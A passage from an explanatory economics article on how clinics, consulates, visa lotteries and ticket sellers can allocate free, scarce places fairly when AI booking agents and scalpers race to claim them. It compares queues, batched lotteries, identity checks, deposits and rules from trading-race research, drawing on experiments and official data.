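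During the first stage, people in the queue groups spent almost two-thirds of their time on the booking page, while people in the lottery groups spent a few seconds there. In the more competitive groups, people had time to count an average of 2.2 pictures correctly under the queue and 6.8 under the lottery. The table shows the average losses for each group in each round.

| Group | Rule | Lost working time | Slots going to people who valued them less | Total loss |
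|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 3 slots | Queue | 979 | 85 | 1,048 |
| 5 people, 3 slots | Lottery | 54 | 59 | 67 |
| 7 people, 2 slots | Queue | 1,243 | 166 | 1,341 |
| 7 people, 2 slots | Lottery | 101 | 147 | 215 |

The totals also include small changes in how fast people worked. Huang and colleagues had expected interruptions to slow down people in the queue, but found no sign of this.

The queue also failed to give slots to the people who valued them most. Most people either left the booking page almost immediately or stayed for nearly the whole four minutes, with little regard for what a slot was worth to them.

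The design favoured the lottery in two ways. Values ranged only from 400 to 600, so giving slots to the people who valued them most achieved little. Giving two slots to the keenest two of seven people, rather than to two at random, would have raised the slots' combined value by only about 125 units on average. The four-minute limit also made it hard for keen people to stand out by waiting longer. An average person could earn about 240 units by counting for four minutes, less than half the average value of a slot, so even people with fairly low values had reason to wait the whole time. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a queue can waste a great deal of time, but it doesn't test cases where a few people have exceptional needs.

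Huang and colleagues also let some groups of seven choose between the two rules, with one slot allocated by queue and one by lottery. They thought that people might distrust a draw they couldn't check, or prefer to feel in control. Between 54 and 59 percent chose the lottery, a majority too small to rule out chance with much confidence. People who valued a slot more were more likely to choose the queue, with an extra 100 units of value raising the probability by 13 to 15 percentage points.

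Offering both a queue and a lottery lets people with strong preferences show them by queueing. With both, the total loss was between 733 and 921 units, less than with a queue alone but far more than with a lottery alone. Such a system would be harder to justify once agents are common, because their users could join the queue without waiting themselves and crowd out the people with strong preferences.

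### People who enter because it is free

Lottery tickets are free, so even people who hardly want the good have no reason to stay out. If all 400 casual newcomers from the earlier example, who each value an appointment at 10 dollars at most, enter the clinic's lottery, net surplus again falls to 2,750 dollars, which is still more than the original line produced.

A small cost of entry can put off most of these people, because people enter only if the cost is no more than the value they place on an appointment multiplied by their chance of winning. Suppose the clinic asks entrants to fill in a form that takes a little over eight minutes, which is worth about 2.80 dollars. Everyone who values an appointment at less than 10 dollars stays out, and 360 people compete for the 100 places. The winners value their appointments at 55 dollars on average, or 5,500 dollars in total, and the entrants together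 spend time worth 1,000 dollars on the form. Net surplus is 4,500 dollars, compared with 2,750 dollars when entry is free.

The form deters casual entrants only if people fill it in themselves. If agents can do it, only claimants without agents still spend eight minutes on it. An allocator that expects agents would need a deterrent that software can't remove, such as a deposit. It would also have to stop people from entering several times, since each duplicate claim is another chance to win.

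### Serving people in random order

A less drastic change is to keep the queue but serve people in random order. *The Curse of the First-in-first-out Queue Discipline* (Platz and Østerdal, 2017) studies services that open at a set time and don't let anyone queue beforehand. Examples include a doctor's phone line that opens in the morning and the Danish tax authority's website, which releases 4.5 million residents' assessments on an announced date.

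In their model everyone is alike, and a person who arrives at time *s* and gets served at time *t* has a payoff of

*w*(*t*) − *c* · (*t* − *s*)

Here *w*(*t*) is the value of being served at time *t*, which falls as time passes, and *c* is the cost of each minute in the queue. If people's arrival times don't change, the order of service has no effect on the average wait. When 60 patients phone at 9:00 and each call takes a minute, they wait about half an hour on average, whatever order they are answered in.

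The order of service affects when people choose to phone. If the office answers calls in order of arrival, phoning a minute earlier puts a patient ahead of everyone who phones later, so many people phone at the start. If it answers the latest caller first, phoning early gives no such advantage, and people spread their calls out more. Platz and Østerdal prove that, among all rules that never leave staff idle while somebody is waiting, serving people in order of arrival is worst for callers and serving the latest arrival first is best. Random order falls somewhere in between.

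This result depends on the fixed opening time. Platz and Østerdal cite a model by de Palma and Fosgerau in which the service is always open and people have a preferred time to use it. In that model, people are as well off under random order as under order of arrival. Random order therefore looks more promising for a timed release than for a service that never closes.

Picking the next caller at random from everyone on the line also removes only part of agents' advantage. Arriving a few milliseconds earlier no longer helps, but an agent that can hold all morning has many more chances to be picked than a patient who has ten minutes to spare. A single draw on Sunday evening gives both the same chance.

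## Collecting requests in batches

A single draw on Sunday evening works if the clinic releases all its appointments together. But people cancel during the week, and if the clinic puts each cancelled appointment back online immediately, whoever is watching the page takes it. Batching handles new and cancelled appointments in the same way. The clinic opens a window, for instance from 9:00 to 18:00 on Monday, and collects requests without confirming any of them. When the window closes, it gives everyone an appointment if there are enough, and draws names if there aren't. If somebody cancels later, the clinic keeps the appointment off the page and adds it to the next batch.

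When a batch has 400 claims for 100 appointments, a claim that an agent makes at 9:00:00 has the same one-in-four chance as one that a bus driver makes at 17:00, after his shift. When the fastest claims won, the 160 people with agents took every appointment. In a batch, they get 40 on average, and the 240 people without agents get 60. If eight people cancel during the week, the next batch has 108 appointments, and each of 400 claimants has a 27 percent chance.

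The clinic also learns how many people it turns away. A site that stops taking bookings when its 100 places are full records 100 bookings, whether 101 people wanted one or 400. Hakimov and colleagues point out that an allocator that sees total demand can add places if its budget allows.

### Black markets for free appointments

The German Foreign Office asked Hakimov and colleagues for help with appointment booking at its consulates. In 2014 many Syrian refugees in Beirut were applying for German visas to join relatives or to study. Open slots disappeared from the booking site almost immediately, but many of the people named in the bookings never turned up. Scalpers charged up to 500 dollars for an appointment at the consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai.

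The Foreign Office waited before reopening cancelled slots, added more slots, handed some of the work to private firms and gave out some appointments by email, but the scalpers remained active. Waiting before reopening a slot doesn't help much, because the scalper knows it must reappear in time for somebody to use it, and his software will detect it first.

Hakimov and colleagues collected similar cases from other countries. Scalpers sold appointments at the US consulate in Chennai and at the immigration service in Dublin, whose new booking system collapsed. An American start-up charged for appointments at driver's licence offices. In China, scalpers resold Apple's free repair appointments and charged up to 50 times the official price for a ticket to see a doctor at a prestigious hospital. The hospitals charged for these tickets, so a black market can form even when a good isn't free, if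 its price is too low to balance demand with supply. Most of this evidence comes from newspapers and official warnings, which show that the markets existed but not what share of appointments was sold in them.

### What the scalper sells

In the model by Hakimov and colleagues, *n* people want one of *m* appointments, and each person privately knows her value, *v*. A scalper can pay a cost, *c*, to enter the market and announce a price, *p*. Each person then either buys from him or applies directly. He sees how many people have bought before he claims any appointments, and he can claim them under his customers' names and invented ones. He refunds any customer who doesn't get an appointment.

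When the site confirms bookings immediately, the scalper books all *m* appointments before anyone else can. Direct applicants get nothing, so a person buys from him whenever *v* is greater than *p*. The scalper enters if he expects his sales to cover *c*. His sales can cover *c* even if there are enough appointments for everyone, because he creates a shortage by blocking the ones he hasn't sold.

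In a batch with more people than appointments, a customer's claim goes into the same draw as everyone else's. If the scalper enters only his customers' names, each person's expected gain is

- (*m* / *n*) · *v* if she applies directly
- (*m* / *n*) · (*v* − *p*) if she buys from the scalper

A patient who values one of the clinic's appointments at 80 dollars expects to gain 20 dollars by applying directly. If she agrees to pay a scalper 10 dollars for a successful claim, she expects to gain only 17.50 dollars. Since the scalper can't improve anyone's chances, nobody has a reason to buy from him at any price, and he stays out of the market.

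Removing the advantage of speed would not be enough to stop scalping. Suppose a clinic allocates 100 appointments by lottery but lets people change the name on a booking. If a scalper submits 39,600 claims under invented names and real patients submit 400, he wins 99 appointments on average, which he then transfers to paying customers.

Fixing the names isn't enough either. If the clinic refuses all transfers but still serves the fastest claimant, the scalper signs up his customers before the release and books in their real names at 9:00:00. Only the combination of a draw and fixed names leaves him with nothing to sell:

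| | Names can change after booking | Names stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest claim wins | He books under invented names and finds customers later | He finds customers first and books in their names |
| The allocator draws lots | He floods the draw and sells what he wins | He can't improve a customer's chances |

Batching prevents a scalper from cancelling an appointment and rebooking it in a customer's name, because the cancelled appointment goes into a later draw, where the customer has the same chance as anyone else. The clinic must still check that the patient who arrives is the person named in the booking.

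A lottery alone doesn't stop scalping if nobody checks identities. For the 2018 football World Cup, FIFA collected ticket applications over a set period and held a lottery where demand exceeded supply. Hakimov and colleagues report that scalpers still sold tickets. According to the American Economic Association, the batch system suits overbooked trains and public offices better than large concerts, where checking everyone's identity is too burdensome.

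### The threat to flood the draw

A scalper who can't sell appointments can still ruin a draw. If he submits his 39,600 invented claims to the clinic, about 99 appointments go to people who don't exist, leaving about one for the 400 real patients.

He might threaten to flood the draw unless somebody buys from him. Once he has a customer, he no longer has a reason to flood it, because that would lower her chance of winning and he earns nothing if she loses. One purchase therefore protects every patient, but each would rather somebody else paid for it.

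The model does allow a scalper to profit from this threat, but not by much. In the appendix to the published article, Hakimov and colleagues calculate that when there are too few appointments, his expected revenue never exceeds 55 percent of the highest value that anyone could place on one. In the clinic example, that limit is 55 dollars for the whole batch, compared with the 7,500 dollars he earned when he could book all the appointments himself. If his costs are higher than 55 dollars, he stays out. This would not deter someone who only wanted to disrupt the clinic.

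Suppose the allocator takes a small deposit and returns it when the person turns up. The scalper's customers would no longer believe his threat to fill the draw with invented names, because he would lose the deposit on every appointment he won under one.

The same deposit deters scalping much less when bookings are immediate. Hakimov and colleagues give an example with 20 people and 15 appointments, where values range evenly from 10 to 100 and the scalper pays 100 to enter. He also loses a deposit of 2 on each booking because he first books under an invented name. He charges 28, sells about 14 appointments and makes an average profit of 259. Someone who values an appointment at 36 has a 21 percent chance of getting one if she applies directly and a 97 percent chance if she buys from him. She expects to gain about 7.6 from applying directly and 7.8 from buying, so she buys.

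### Scalpers in the laboratory

Hakimov and colleagues tested the two systems with 240 participants at the Technical University Berlin, divided into 40 groups of one scalper and five appointment seekers. Each round had four slots. All five seekers wanted a slot in high-demand rounds, but only three did in low-demand rounds. Each active seeker learned her own value for a slot, between 50 and 100 points. The scalper decided whether to pay 150 points to enter and, if he did, set a price.

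Each group played 40 rounds in blocks of five. The first four blocks were immediate booking under high and then low demand, followed by the batch system under high and then low demand. Each group then repeated the sequence. A computer made the bookings and always served the scalper first under immediate booking, so the experiment tests whether people understand the incentives each system creates, not how fast they can book.

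Under immediate booking and high demand, the theory predicts a price of 60 points. Each seeker has an 80 percent chance of valuing a slot above this, so the scalper expects to sell 3.67 slots and earn about 70 points after paying the entry cost. Under low demand, he can sell three slots at 50 points each and break even. In the batch system, he should stay out regardless of demand.

The table gives averages from the second time each group played a block. Scalpers who stayed out count as earning zero profit. Seekers' payoffs under high demand are scaled up by a quarter because only four of the five could get a slot.

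| System and demand | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's profit | Seekers' payoff | Predicted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, high | 79% | 23 | 37 | 18 |
| Immediate, low | 47% | −20 | 55 | 25 |
| Batch, high | 20.5% | −23 | 69 | 75 |
| Batch, low | 7.5% | −10 | 74 | 75 |

Scalpers made money only under immediate booking with high demand, and seekers did better in the batch system at both levels of demand. When the groups first played the high-demand batch rounds, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered in the opening round. Only six entered in the last of these rounds in the second half of the experiment. Scalpers entered 137 times under these conditions and made a profit only twice, of 15 points each time.

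Every group started with immediate booking, so some of this decline could be due to growing experience with the game. But when immediate booking returned halfway through, most scalpers entered the high-demand market again, which is good evidence that they were responding to the rule.

Seekers resisted the scalpers more than the theory predicts. Under immediate booking, they refused about a quarter of the offers that would have left them better off. They may have hoped the scalper would leave some slots free, or wanted to punish him for blocking them. Their refusals help explain why scalpers earned less than predicted. In the batch system, some scalpers tried to force sales by flooding the draw, but seekers were no more likely to buy in the next round.

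Under high demand, about 90 percent of slots went to seekers in both systems. Immediate booking lost slots because seekers refused to buy, and the batch system lost them because some scalpers flooded the draw. Under low demand, the batch system gave seekers about 95 percent of the slots they could use, compared with 80 to 85 percent for immediate booking.

Scalpers' prices also steered slots slightly toward the seekers who valued them most. Hakimov and colleagues ranked the seekers in each round by how much they valued a slot, with 1 for the highest. In high-demand rounds where all four slots went to seekers, the average rank of those who got one was 2.88 under immediate booking and 3.01 in the batch system. The average would be 3 if slots were assigned at random and 2.5 if they went to the four seekers who valued them most, so scalpers' prices achieved only about a quarter of the possible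 improvement over random assignment.

A batch system stops scalpers from providing a real service, but they can still pretend to provide one. The shortage in the experiment was mild, with four slots for five people. A patient with a one-in-four chance who has lost for two months may be more willing to believe someone who claims to have connections. The German consulate in Beirut warned that some agencies sent forged confirmations.

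### Embassies chose waiting lists

IPP recommended in 2021 that public offices collect requests in batches. There appears to be no published evaluation of an office that has switched to batches, so the laboratory experiment remains the main evidence. Several German missions have adopted waiting lists instead.

In *Introduction of appointment waiting lists in some C-visa categories as of 01.06.2026* (2026), the German Embassy in London announced that its service provider would start waiting lists in London and Manchester for some short-stay visas, to protect applicants from expensive and fraudulent booking agencies. The embassy allocates appointments first come, first served, and advises people to register as soon as they know roughly when they will travel. The German Embassy in Rabat also uses waiting lists for some visas, and warns applicants against paying anyone who promises a faster appointment.

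Newspapers have reported allegations that bots and brokers capture visa appointments in Turkey and resell them. Turkish Minute's *Schengen countries respond to claims bots feed Turkey's visa appointment black market* quotes the German Embassy as saying that its new waiting list prevents companies from reserving appointments in bulk. The embassy is describing its own system and gives no figures from before and after the change.

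A waiting list blocks the scalper's cancellation trick, since a cancelled appointment goes to the next person on the list. It also leaves an agent little to do after registering its user. But the order of registration still matters, so fast agents could fill the top of a list on the day it opens.

Hakimov and colleagues considered waiting lists but preferred batches. Someone on a list doesn't know when her turn will come, which is hard for an applicant who has to travel a long way to a consulate. People may also join before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat had reached 20 years, parents registered their newborn children. Joining early is less of a problem with a visa list because the embassy in London accepts applications no earlier than six months before the trip.

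The German missions in Australia still let applicants book immediately, and advise them to check the booking page often and at different times of day because new appointments keep appearing. An AI agent can follow this advice far more easily than an applicant with a job.

### Trading races on stock exchanges

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) had already proposed batching for stock exchanges, where firms spend heavily on speed. Hakimov and colleagues compare their system with that proposal.

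Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when public news makes it worth £10.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine rivals try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the firm is too late nine times out of ten. It has to recover these losses by setting slightly worse prices for everyone it trades with, including ordinary investors.

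Budish and his co-authors found that competition had made these races faster without making them less profitable. They studied two products that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. A profitable gap between the two prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. One company spent about 300 million dollars on a more direct cable between the two cities, which shortened the round trip by three milliseconds.

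They proposed that exchanges hold auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would treat all orders within an interval as simultaneous and carry out the resulting trades at a single price. In the example, the nine rivals would have to outbid one another until the price was close to £10.05, which would leave almost no profit from being quick.

A faster firm would still gain if news arrived so late in an interval that only its own order could get in. For a firm that is faster by *δ* when each interval lasts *τ*, the chance of this is roughly

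*δ* / *τ*

If an exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, a speed advantage of a tenth of a millisecond would matter about once in 1,000 times.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured how often such races happen. It used nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market data leave out these failed attempts, much as a booking site's list of appointments leaves out the people who were too slow.

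In the study, shares in the largest British companies had about one race a minute per company. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

Each race was worth only about half the smallest amount a share's price can move, but the sums add up. Aquilina and his co-authors estimated that races cost investors about 0.005 percent of the value they trade, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Ending the races would reduce one standard measure of trading costs by 17 percent. They estimated that races in stock markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year, but they extrapolated this figure from a short period on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the counts for London.

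A clinic can copy the timing of such auctions but not the way they choose winners. An exchange allocates shares by price, so they go to the highest bidders, who pay the seller. The clinic won't charge, so it must choose winners by lottery, and they keep the full value of what they receive.

The clinic also has to make sure that no patient enters its free draw more than once, because each extra entry improves that patient's chances. An exchange can run its auctions without checking how many bids come from one person, since a trader who sends the same bid ten times has to pay for ten lots of shares if all the bids succeed.

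### How long to keep the window open

A window of a tenth of a second is long enough on an exchange because the competing machines react in a tiny fraction of that time. The clinic needs a longer one because its patients may be free hours apart. If it opened its window for one minute at 9:00, all agents would have the same chance, but the bus driver would be driving and unable to claim. With a 24-hour window, nearly everyone would have some free time to claim, whatever shift they work.

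Frequent draws can again give an advantage to those who keep trying. Suppose the clinic replaces its Monday batch with five daily draws for 20 appointments each. If all 400 people enter every day until they win, each still has a 25 percent chance over the week. But a patient who enters only on Monday has a 5 percent chance, so patients whose agents enter every draw have an advantage over those who forget. The clinic can prevent this by automatically carrying unsuccessful requests into the next draw until the patient wins or withdraws.

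A longer window means a longer wait for an answer. Hakimov and colleagues suggest a window of about a day, and consider the inconvenience of that delay small compared with the drawbacks of the alternatives. With a window of a week, people who claim at random times wait three and a half days on average to hear whether they have a place. In the meantime they can't easily arrange leave from work or book a train.

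Some patients will protect themselves against losing a draw by requesting appointments at several clinics. A patient who enters three separate draws with a one-in-four chance in each has about a 16 percent chance of winning more than one appointment. If she does, she has to cancel the extra ones early enough for somebody else to use them.

Late cancellations are the hardest to fit into batches. A Wednesday morning appointment cancelled on Tuesday afternoon will go unused if the clinic keeps it for the following Monday. The clinic could instead use Monday's draw to rank all 400 claimants, then phone the unsuccessful ones in that order whenever an appointment becomes free at short notice. A scalper still couldn't direct a cancelled appointment to his customer, and nobody would gain by watching the page.

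Urgent patients can't wait for repeated draws. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra lottery tickets to people with urgent needs or long waits. If 40 of the clinic's 400 patients are urgent and receive four tickets each, while the others receive one, about 61 percent of the urgent patients get an appointment, compared with 21 percent of the others. About 16 urgent patients still go without, so booking all urgent patients before the draw protects them better.

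An allocator can sometimes make the delay less harmful instead. *Neues Verfahren zur Vereinbarung von Terminen / New procedure for making appointments*, from Berlin's immigration office (Landesamt für Einwanderung), describes a separate procedure for people whose residence permit has expired or will expire within four weeks. They send a message through a contact form, and the office treats it as an application and assigns them an appointment. Their existing permit continues to count as valid until the appointment, so they can keep working or studying. Short-stay Schengen visas still end on their expiry date.

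## Checking that each claim stands for one person's real demand

A lottery gives people equal chances only if each person has one ticket. Suppose the clinic draws 100 names without checking identities, and someone adds 1,000 invented patients to the 400 real ones. On average, about 71 of the 100 appointments go to invented patients (100 × 1,000/1,400), and a real patient's chance of getting one drops from 25 to about 7 percent. If the 71 appointments go unused, net surplus falls from 5,000 to about 1,430 dollars, not much more than the line at the door produced.

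Real patients can also distort the draw. If one patient enters ten times under different spellings of her name and the other 399 enter once, she has a 94 percent chance of winning at least one appointment. If all 400 enter ten times, each patient's chance returns to about one in four, and the clinic has 4,000 entries to process. An AI agent could make the nine extra entries with almost no effort from its user.

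### The American visa lottery

The lottery for H-1B visas had this problem on a large scale. An H-1B visa lets a US employer hire a foreign worker for a job that requires a degree, and the government can grant up to 85,000 a year under its cap. By law, it must issue them in the order employers file petitions, but US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery when demand exceeds the cap. Since 2020, employers have first submitted a short online registration for each worker, and they can file a petition only for workers whose registrations are selected.

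Until 2024, USCIS's H-1B visa lottery selected registrations rather than people, so a worker registered by five employers had five chances to be selected. Some workers had several real job offers, but USCIS suspected that some employers were working together to improve a worker's odds. According to the National Law Review, the number of workers with at least five registrations rose from 700 in fiscal year 2021 to 9,155 in fiscal year 2023, and one worker had more than 83.

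The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the H-1B lottery so that each worker enters once, however many employers register her. If she is selected, all of them may file a petition for her. Extra registrations don't improve her chances, so USCIS doesn't have to work out which ones are honest.

The table shows eligible registrations before and after the change. The registration counts come from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The numbers of workers for 2024 and 2025 come from USCIS data that MyAttorneyUSA (2025) reproduces, and the 2026 number of workers follows by subtraction.

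| Fiscal year | What USCIS drew | Eligible registrations | Of these, for workers registered more than once | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Registrations | 758,994 | 408,891 | about 446,000 |
| 2025 | Workers | 470,342 | 47,314 | about 442,000 |
| 2026 | Workers | 343,981 | 7,828 | 336,000 to 340,000 |

In the last lottery under the old rule, about 96,000 workers had more than one registration, averaging more than four each. They made up about a fifth of the workers but had 54 percent of the registrations. A year later, registrations had fallen by 38 percent, while the number of workers had fallen by only about 1 percent.

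An employer that really wanted a worker still had to register her, since only employers that had registered could file a petition. Most of the registrations that disappeared were therefore probably valuable only as extra entries. USCIS was also investigating more suspected fraud at the time, so the new rule may not have caused the whole drop. Removing duplicates can't explain the second fall, in fiscal 2026, because about 100,000 fewer workers took part.

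Once each worker had only one entry, the government could decide who should have more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each worker between one and four entries, depending on how high the offered wage is for the occupation and area. TRAC, a research organisation that analyses US government data, lists the expected chances of selection as 15 percent at the lowest wage level and 61 percent at the highest, compared with about 30 percent for everyone in an equal draw. A clinic that gives urgent patients extra entries likewise has to make sure that nobody can create their own.

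Bloomberg Government's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) reports that USCIS first used the weighted draw in March 2026. Registrations from that year are of little use for judging the one-ticket rule, because employers also faced a new $100,000 fee for many workers hired from abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* cites a projection of 195,000 to 235,000 registrations and gives the fee as the most likely main cause of the decline.

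### A real person or an unaided one

Website operators who ask visitors to prove that they are human may want to know whether a real person is behind the claim or whether that person acted without software. These are separate questions, as the table shows.

| Who makes the claim | Does a real person want the place? | Did a person act without an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient, for herself | Yes | Yes |
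| A patient's agent, in her name | Yes | No |
| A scalper who types invented names by hand | No | Yes |
| A scalper's script that submits invented names | No | No |

A passport check would let through the patient and her agent but neither kind of scalper. A puzzle that only people could solve would block the patient's agent and let through the scalper who types by hand. Such puzzles are also unreliable. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal for institutions that receive more documents than they can review, Naito (2026) notes that people now widely circumvent tests meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines.

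In a random draw, the clinic only needs to check that each entry stands for a different real patient, because every entry has the same chance no matter who submitted it. Under first come, first served, that check isn't enough, because the fastest agents would still win. Identity checks such as those India's railways use for some online bookings therefore prevent bookings for invented passengers, but they don't stop fast software from booking ahead of people.

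### Linking claims to documents

Identity binding links each claim to something a person has only one of, such as a passport or a patient number. A valid number alone is weak evidence that its owner made or agreed to the claim, since resellers of British driving tests used real learners' licence numbers. To establish that a patient did so, a clinic has to ask her to confirm the claim, for instance through an account only she controls.

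The clinic also has to decide when to check. If it checks documents only when patients arrive, it can turn away someone who bought another person's appointment, but it can't recover a slot that an invented patient has already blocked. Checking everyone before the draw prevents this, but then 400 patients have to send in documents, and 300 of them won't get an appointment.

The clinic could inspect fewer documents by asking everyone for a document number, then checking only the winners' documents and replacing any winners who fail. With 1,000 invented entries, the clinic would draw about 350 names before it found 100 real patients, and only those 100 would have to show a document. Similarly, employers in the H-1B lottery give a passport or travel document number when they register a worker and supply evidence of it with the petition. But if a scalper submitted 39,600 invented entries, as in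 the batching example, the clinic would have to draw about 10,000 names, so it would need an automatic check or a fee or other burden on entry.

Some honest people don't have the right document. The Department of Homeland Security planned to require a passport from every H-1B worker, but it decided to accept other valid travel documents after commenters raised the cases of refugees and stateless people. It also lets USCIS accept changed details when, for example, a worker has married or replaced a stolen passport.

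Suppose that 20 of the clinic's 400 patients have no document it accepts. In a draw among only the 400 real patients, these 20 would win five appointments on average. If 1,000 invented patients also enter, they would win only between one and two. Checking documents shuts the 20 out entirely but gives the other 380 patients all 100 appointments instead of about 27. The check is clearly worthwhile if the clinic looks only at how many appointments go to real patients, but the 20 it shuts out may be among those with the fewest other places to go. The clinic could reserve five appointments for them and let a nurse or social worker confirm in person who they are.

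Identity checks also create records. Naito recommends storing only a pseudonymous link between the check and the submission, deleting it once it is no longer needed for audits, and not sharing it with other institutions. A clinic must know whom it treats, but it has no lasting need for a list of people who lost the draw. At an addiction clinic, such a list could harm people who never got an appointment, so the clinic should delete it after each draw or once it has filled late cancellations.

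### Places that nobody can pass on

A place is non-transferable if only the person named in the claim can use it. Making places non-transferable makes borrowed identities much less useful. If a scalper paid 1,000 strangers to lend him their real names and documents, he would win about 71 of the clinic's appointments. But only the strangers could attend them, so he would have nothing to sell to other patients.

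Honest winners lose some flexibility under the rule. A woman who falls ill on the day of a concert can't give her ticket to her sister, and the organiser has to check names at the door, which takes staff and slows entry. The organiser can limit the loss by refunding returned tickets, but it must then reallocate them through another draw or a ranked list. Otherwise, a scalper could transfer a ticket by cancelling and rebooking it.

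### Proving personhood without giving a name

A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital pass that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who she is. Typically, an issuer checks her once, perhaps by reading her passport or scanning her iris, and tries to give each person only one pass. When she enters a draw, her phone uses the pass to create a code for that website. The website recognises the code if she tries to enter again, but it can't use the code to find her name or link it to the codes she uses on other sites.

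Such a credential protects privacy better than a passport number does, provided the issuer keeps its records safe. It doesn't remove the problem of exclusion, because people still have to travel to an issuer or own a suitable phone, and those without documents may fail the issuer's check for the same reason they would fail the clinic's.

A single issuer with weak checks can also undermine the one-person limit. If the clinic accepts passes from three issuers that don't compare records, a patient with all three can enter three times, raising her chance from 25 to 58 percent if everyone else enters once. People can also lend or sell their passes. An organiser can make this harder by asking the winner to show the same code at the door, but a seller may hand over their phone for the evening.

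A credential can't prove that its holder acted without an agent, because she may let the agent use it. It also doesn't show how much she wants the place. Anonymity during the draw adds little for a clinic, which will learn its patients' names anyway. It is more useful to a concert organiser that wants to limit each fan to one entry but has no other reason to know who the fans are.

### Deposits and missed appointments

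The casual newcomers from earlier examples, who value an appointment at 10 dollars at most, would pass every identity check. A refundable deposit tests whether someone expects to use the place. Suppose that each entrant pays the clinic 20 dollars, which it returns to losers after the draw and to winners when they turn up. Someone with a probability *q* of missing the appointment has reason to enter if

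(1 − *q*) · *v* ≥ *q* · *D*

where *v* is what attending is worth to her and *D* is the deposit. Someone with a 10 percent chance of missing it enters if she values it at about 2.20 dollars or more. Someone who is as likely to miss it as to attend has to value it at 20 dollars.

The deposit therefore deters people who doubt that they will come, not necessarily those who care little about the appointment. A newcomer who is certain to attend risks nothing, so he still enters even if the appointment is worth only 3 dollars to him. A patient whose illness makes her miss three appointments in ten must value one at about 8.60 dollars before entering is worthwhile, although she may want it as much as everyone else does.

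Deposits are more effective against invented patients. Someone who enters 1,000 of them has to put down $20,000 before the draw, and loses about $1,430 when the 71 who win appointments don't turn up. But if patients can transfer their appointments, a scalper can sell each one for up to $75 and recover the deposit when the buyer attends. So deposits work best when the clinic also prevents anyone from changing the name on a booking.

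Deposits also make access depend on ability to pay, which free appointments were supposed to prevent. Lending the clinic 20 dollars for a week costs a patient with savings a few cents, but a patient whose account is empty can't do it at all. If 80 of the 400 patients can't spare the money, their chance of getting an appointment falls from 25 percent to zero, while everyone else's rises to 31 percent. The clinic could waive the deposit for poorer patients, but it would have to verify their identities, or a scalper would claim the waiver for patients he had invented.

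A clinic can instead charge people a penalty after they miss an appointment. Nobody then needs cash in advance, but the clinic can collect only from people it can find, so an invented patient never pays. The clinic could also bar anyone who misses an appointment from the next draw. That would take no money from anyone, but it would be a weaker deterrent for people who value an appointment less. If the draw gives each person a one-in-four chance, being barred is like losing about 20 dollars for someone who values an appointment at 80 dollars, but only 2 dollars for someone who values it at 8. The clinic might excuse a first absence so that a very ill patient doesn't lose her next chance of care.

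### When the allocator can't count people

Some allocators can't tell how many people are behind the accounts on their website. *Reversing Reserve Logic* (Odahara, 2026) asks how such an allocator could use deposits to protect the people it wants to serve. In the model, *K* intended users, such as fans, want a single place. They may face a scalable entrant, an automated buyer that can open any number of accounts and put down larger deposits than most fans can afford.

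Only the account with the highest deposit can win. The allocator doesn't know who owns that account, but it can see the next-highest deposit, which Odahara calls the strongest rival. If the leader is a fan, the strongest rival is the highest deposit among the other *K* − 1 fans. If the leader is the entrant, it is the highest among all *K* fans, so it tends to be larger. A strongest rival of size *m* is

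*K* / (*K* − 1) · *F*(*m*)

times as likely when the leader is the entrant as when the leader is a fan who has put down the same amount. Here *F*(*m*) is the share of fans who can afford *m* at most. With two fans, the ratio is 0.2 if only 10 percent of fans can afford no more than the rival's deposit, and 1.8 if 90 percent can. A very high rival deposit is therefore evidence against the leader.

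Odahara derives the rule that leaves fans best off among rules that depend only on an account's own deposit and its strongest rival. For example, suppose that two fans each value the place at 150 dollars and the entrant values it at 95. Nobody can put down more than 100 dollars, and what fans can afford is spread evenly up to that limit. If an account leads with 100 dollars, the allocator should do the following:

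- If the rival put down less than about 54 dollars, give the leader the place and return the deposit.
- If the rival put down between about 54 and 86 dollars, give the leader the place but keep the deposit.
- If the rival put down more than about 86 dollars, keep the deposit and give the place to nobody.

The threat of wasting a place hurts the entrant more than the fans, even though it seems perverse to waste a place that two fans want. When the entrant puts down 100 dollars, at least one of the two fans exceeds 86 dollars 26 percent of the time, compared with only 14 percent for the other fan when a fan puts down 100 dollars. The rule makes the entrant's expected profit exactly zero, while fans still gain on average.

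If the entrant stays away, the allocator withholds the place in only 2.9 percent of cases, because fans seldom have such large deposits. Fans' total surplus is 4.7 percent higher than under the best rule that always serves the leader. If the entrant values the place at 90 dollars instead of 95, the improvement is only 1.2 percent, and if it values the place below 75 dollars, the allocator should never withhold the place. If the entrant values the place at more than 100 dollars, the allocator can keep the entrant out only by sometimes withholding the place, since the entrant could otherwise put down 100 dollars every time and profit.

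The clue also becomes weaker as the number of fans grows, so for a popular concert the strongest rival would reveal very little about who is in the lead. The ratio can't exceed *K* / (*K* − 1), which is 2 with two fans, 1.11 with ten and about 1.003 with 400. In the example, withholding does better than always serving the leader once the entrant's value reaches 75 dollars. Under Odahara's condition, that threshold rises to about 98.50 dollars with ten fans.

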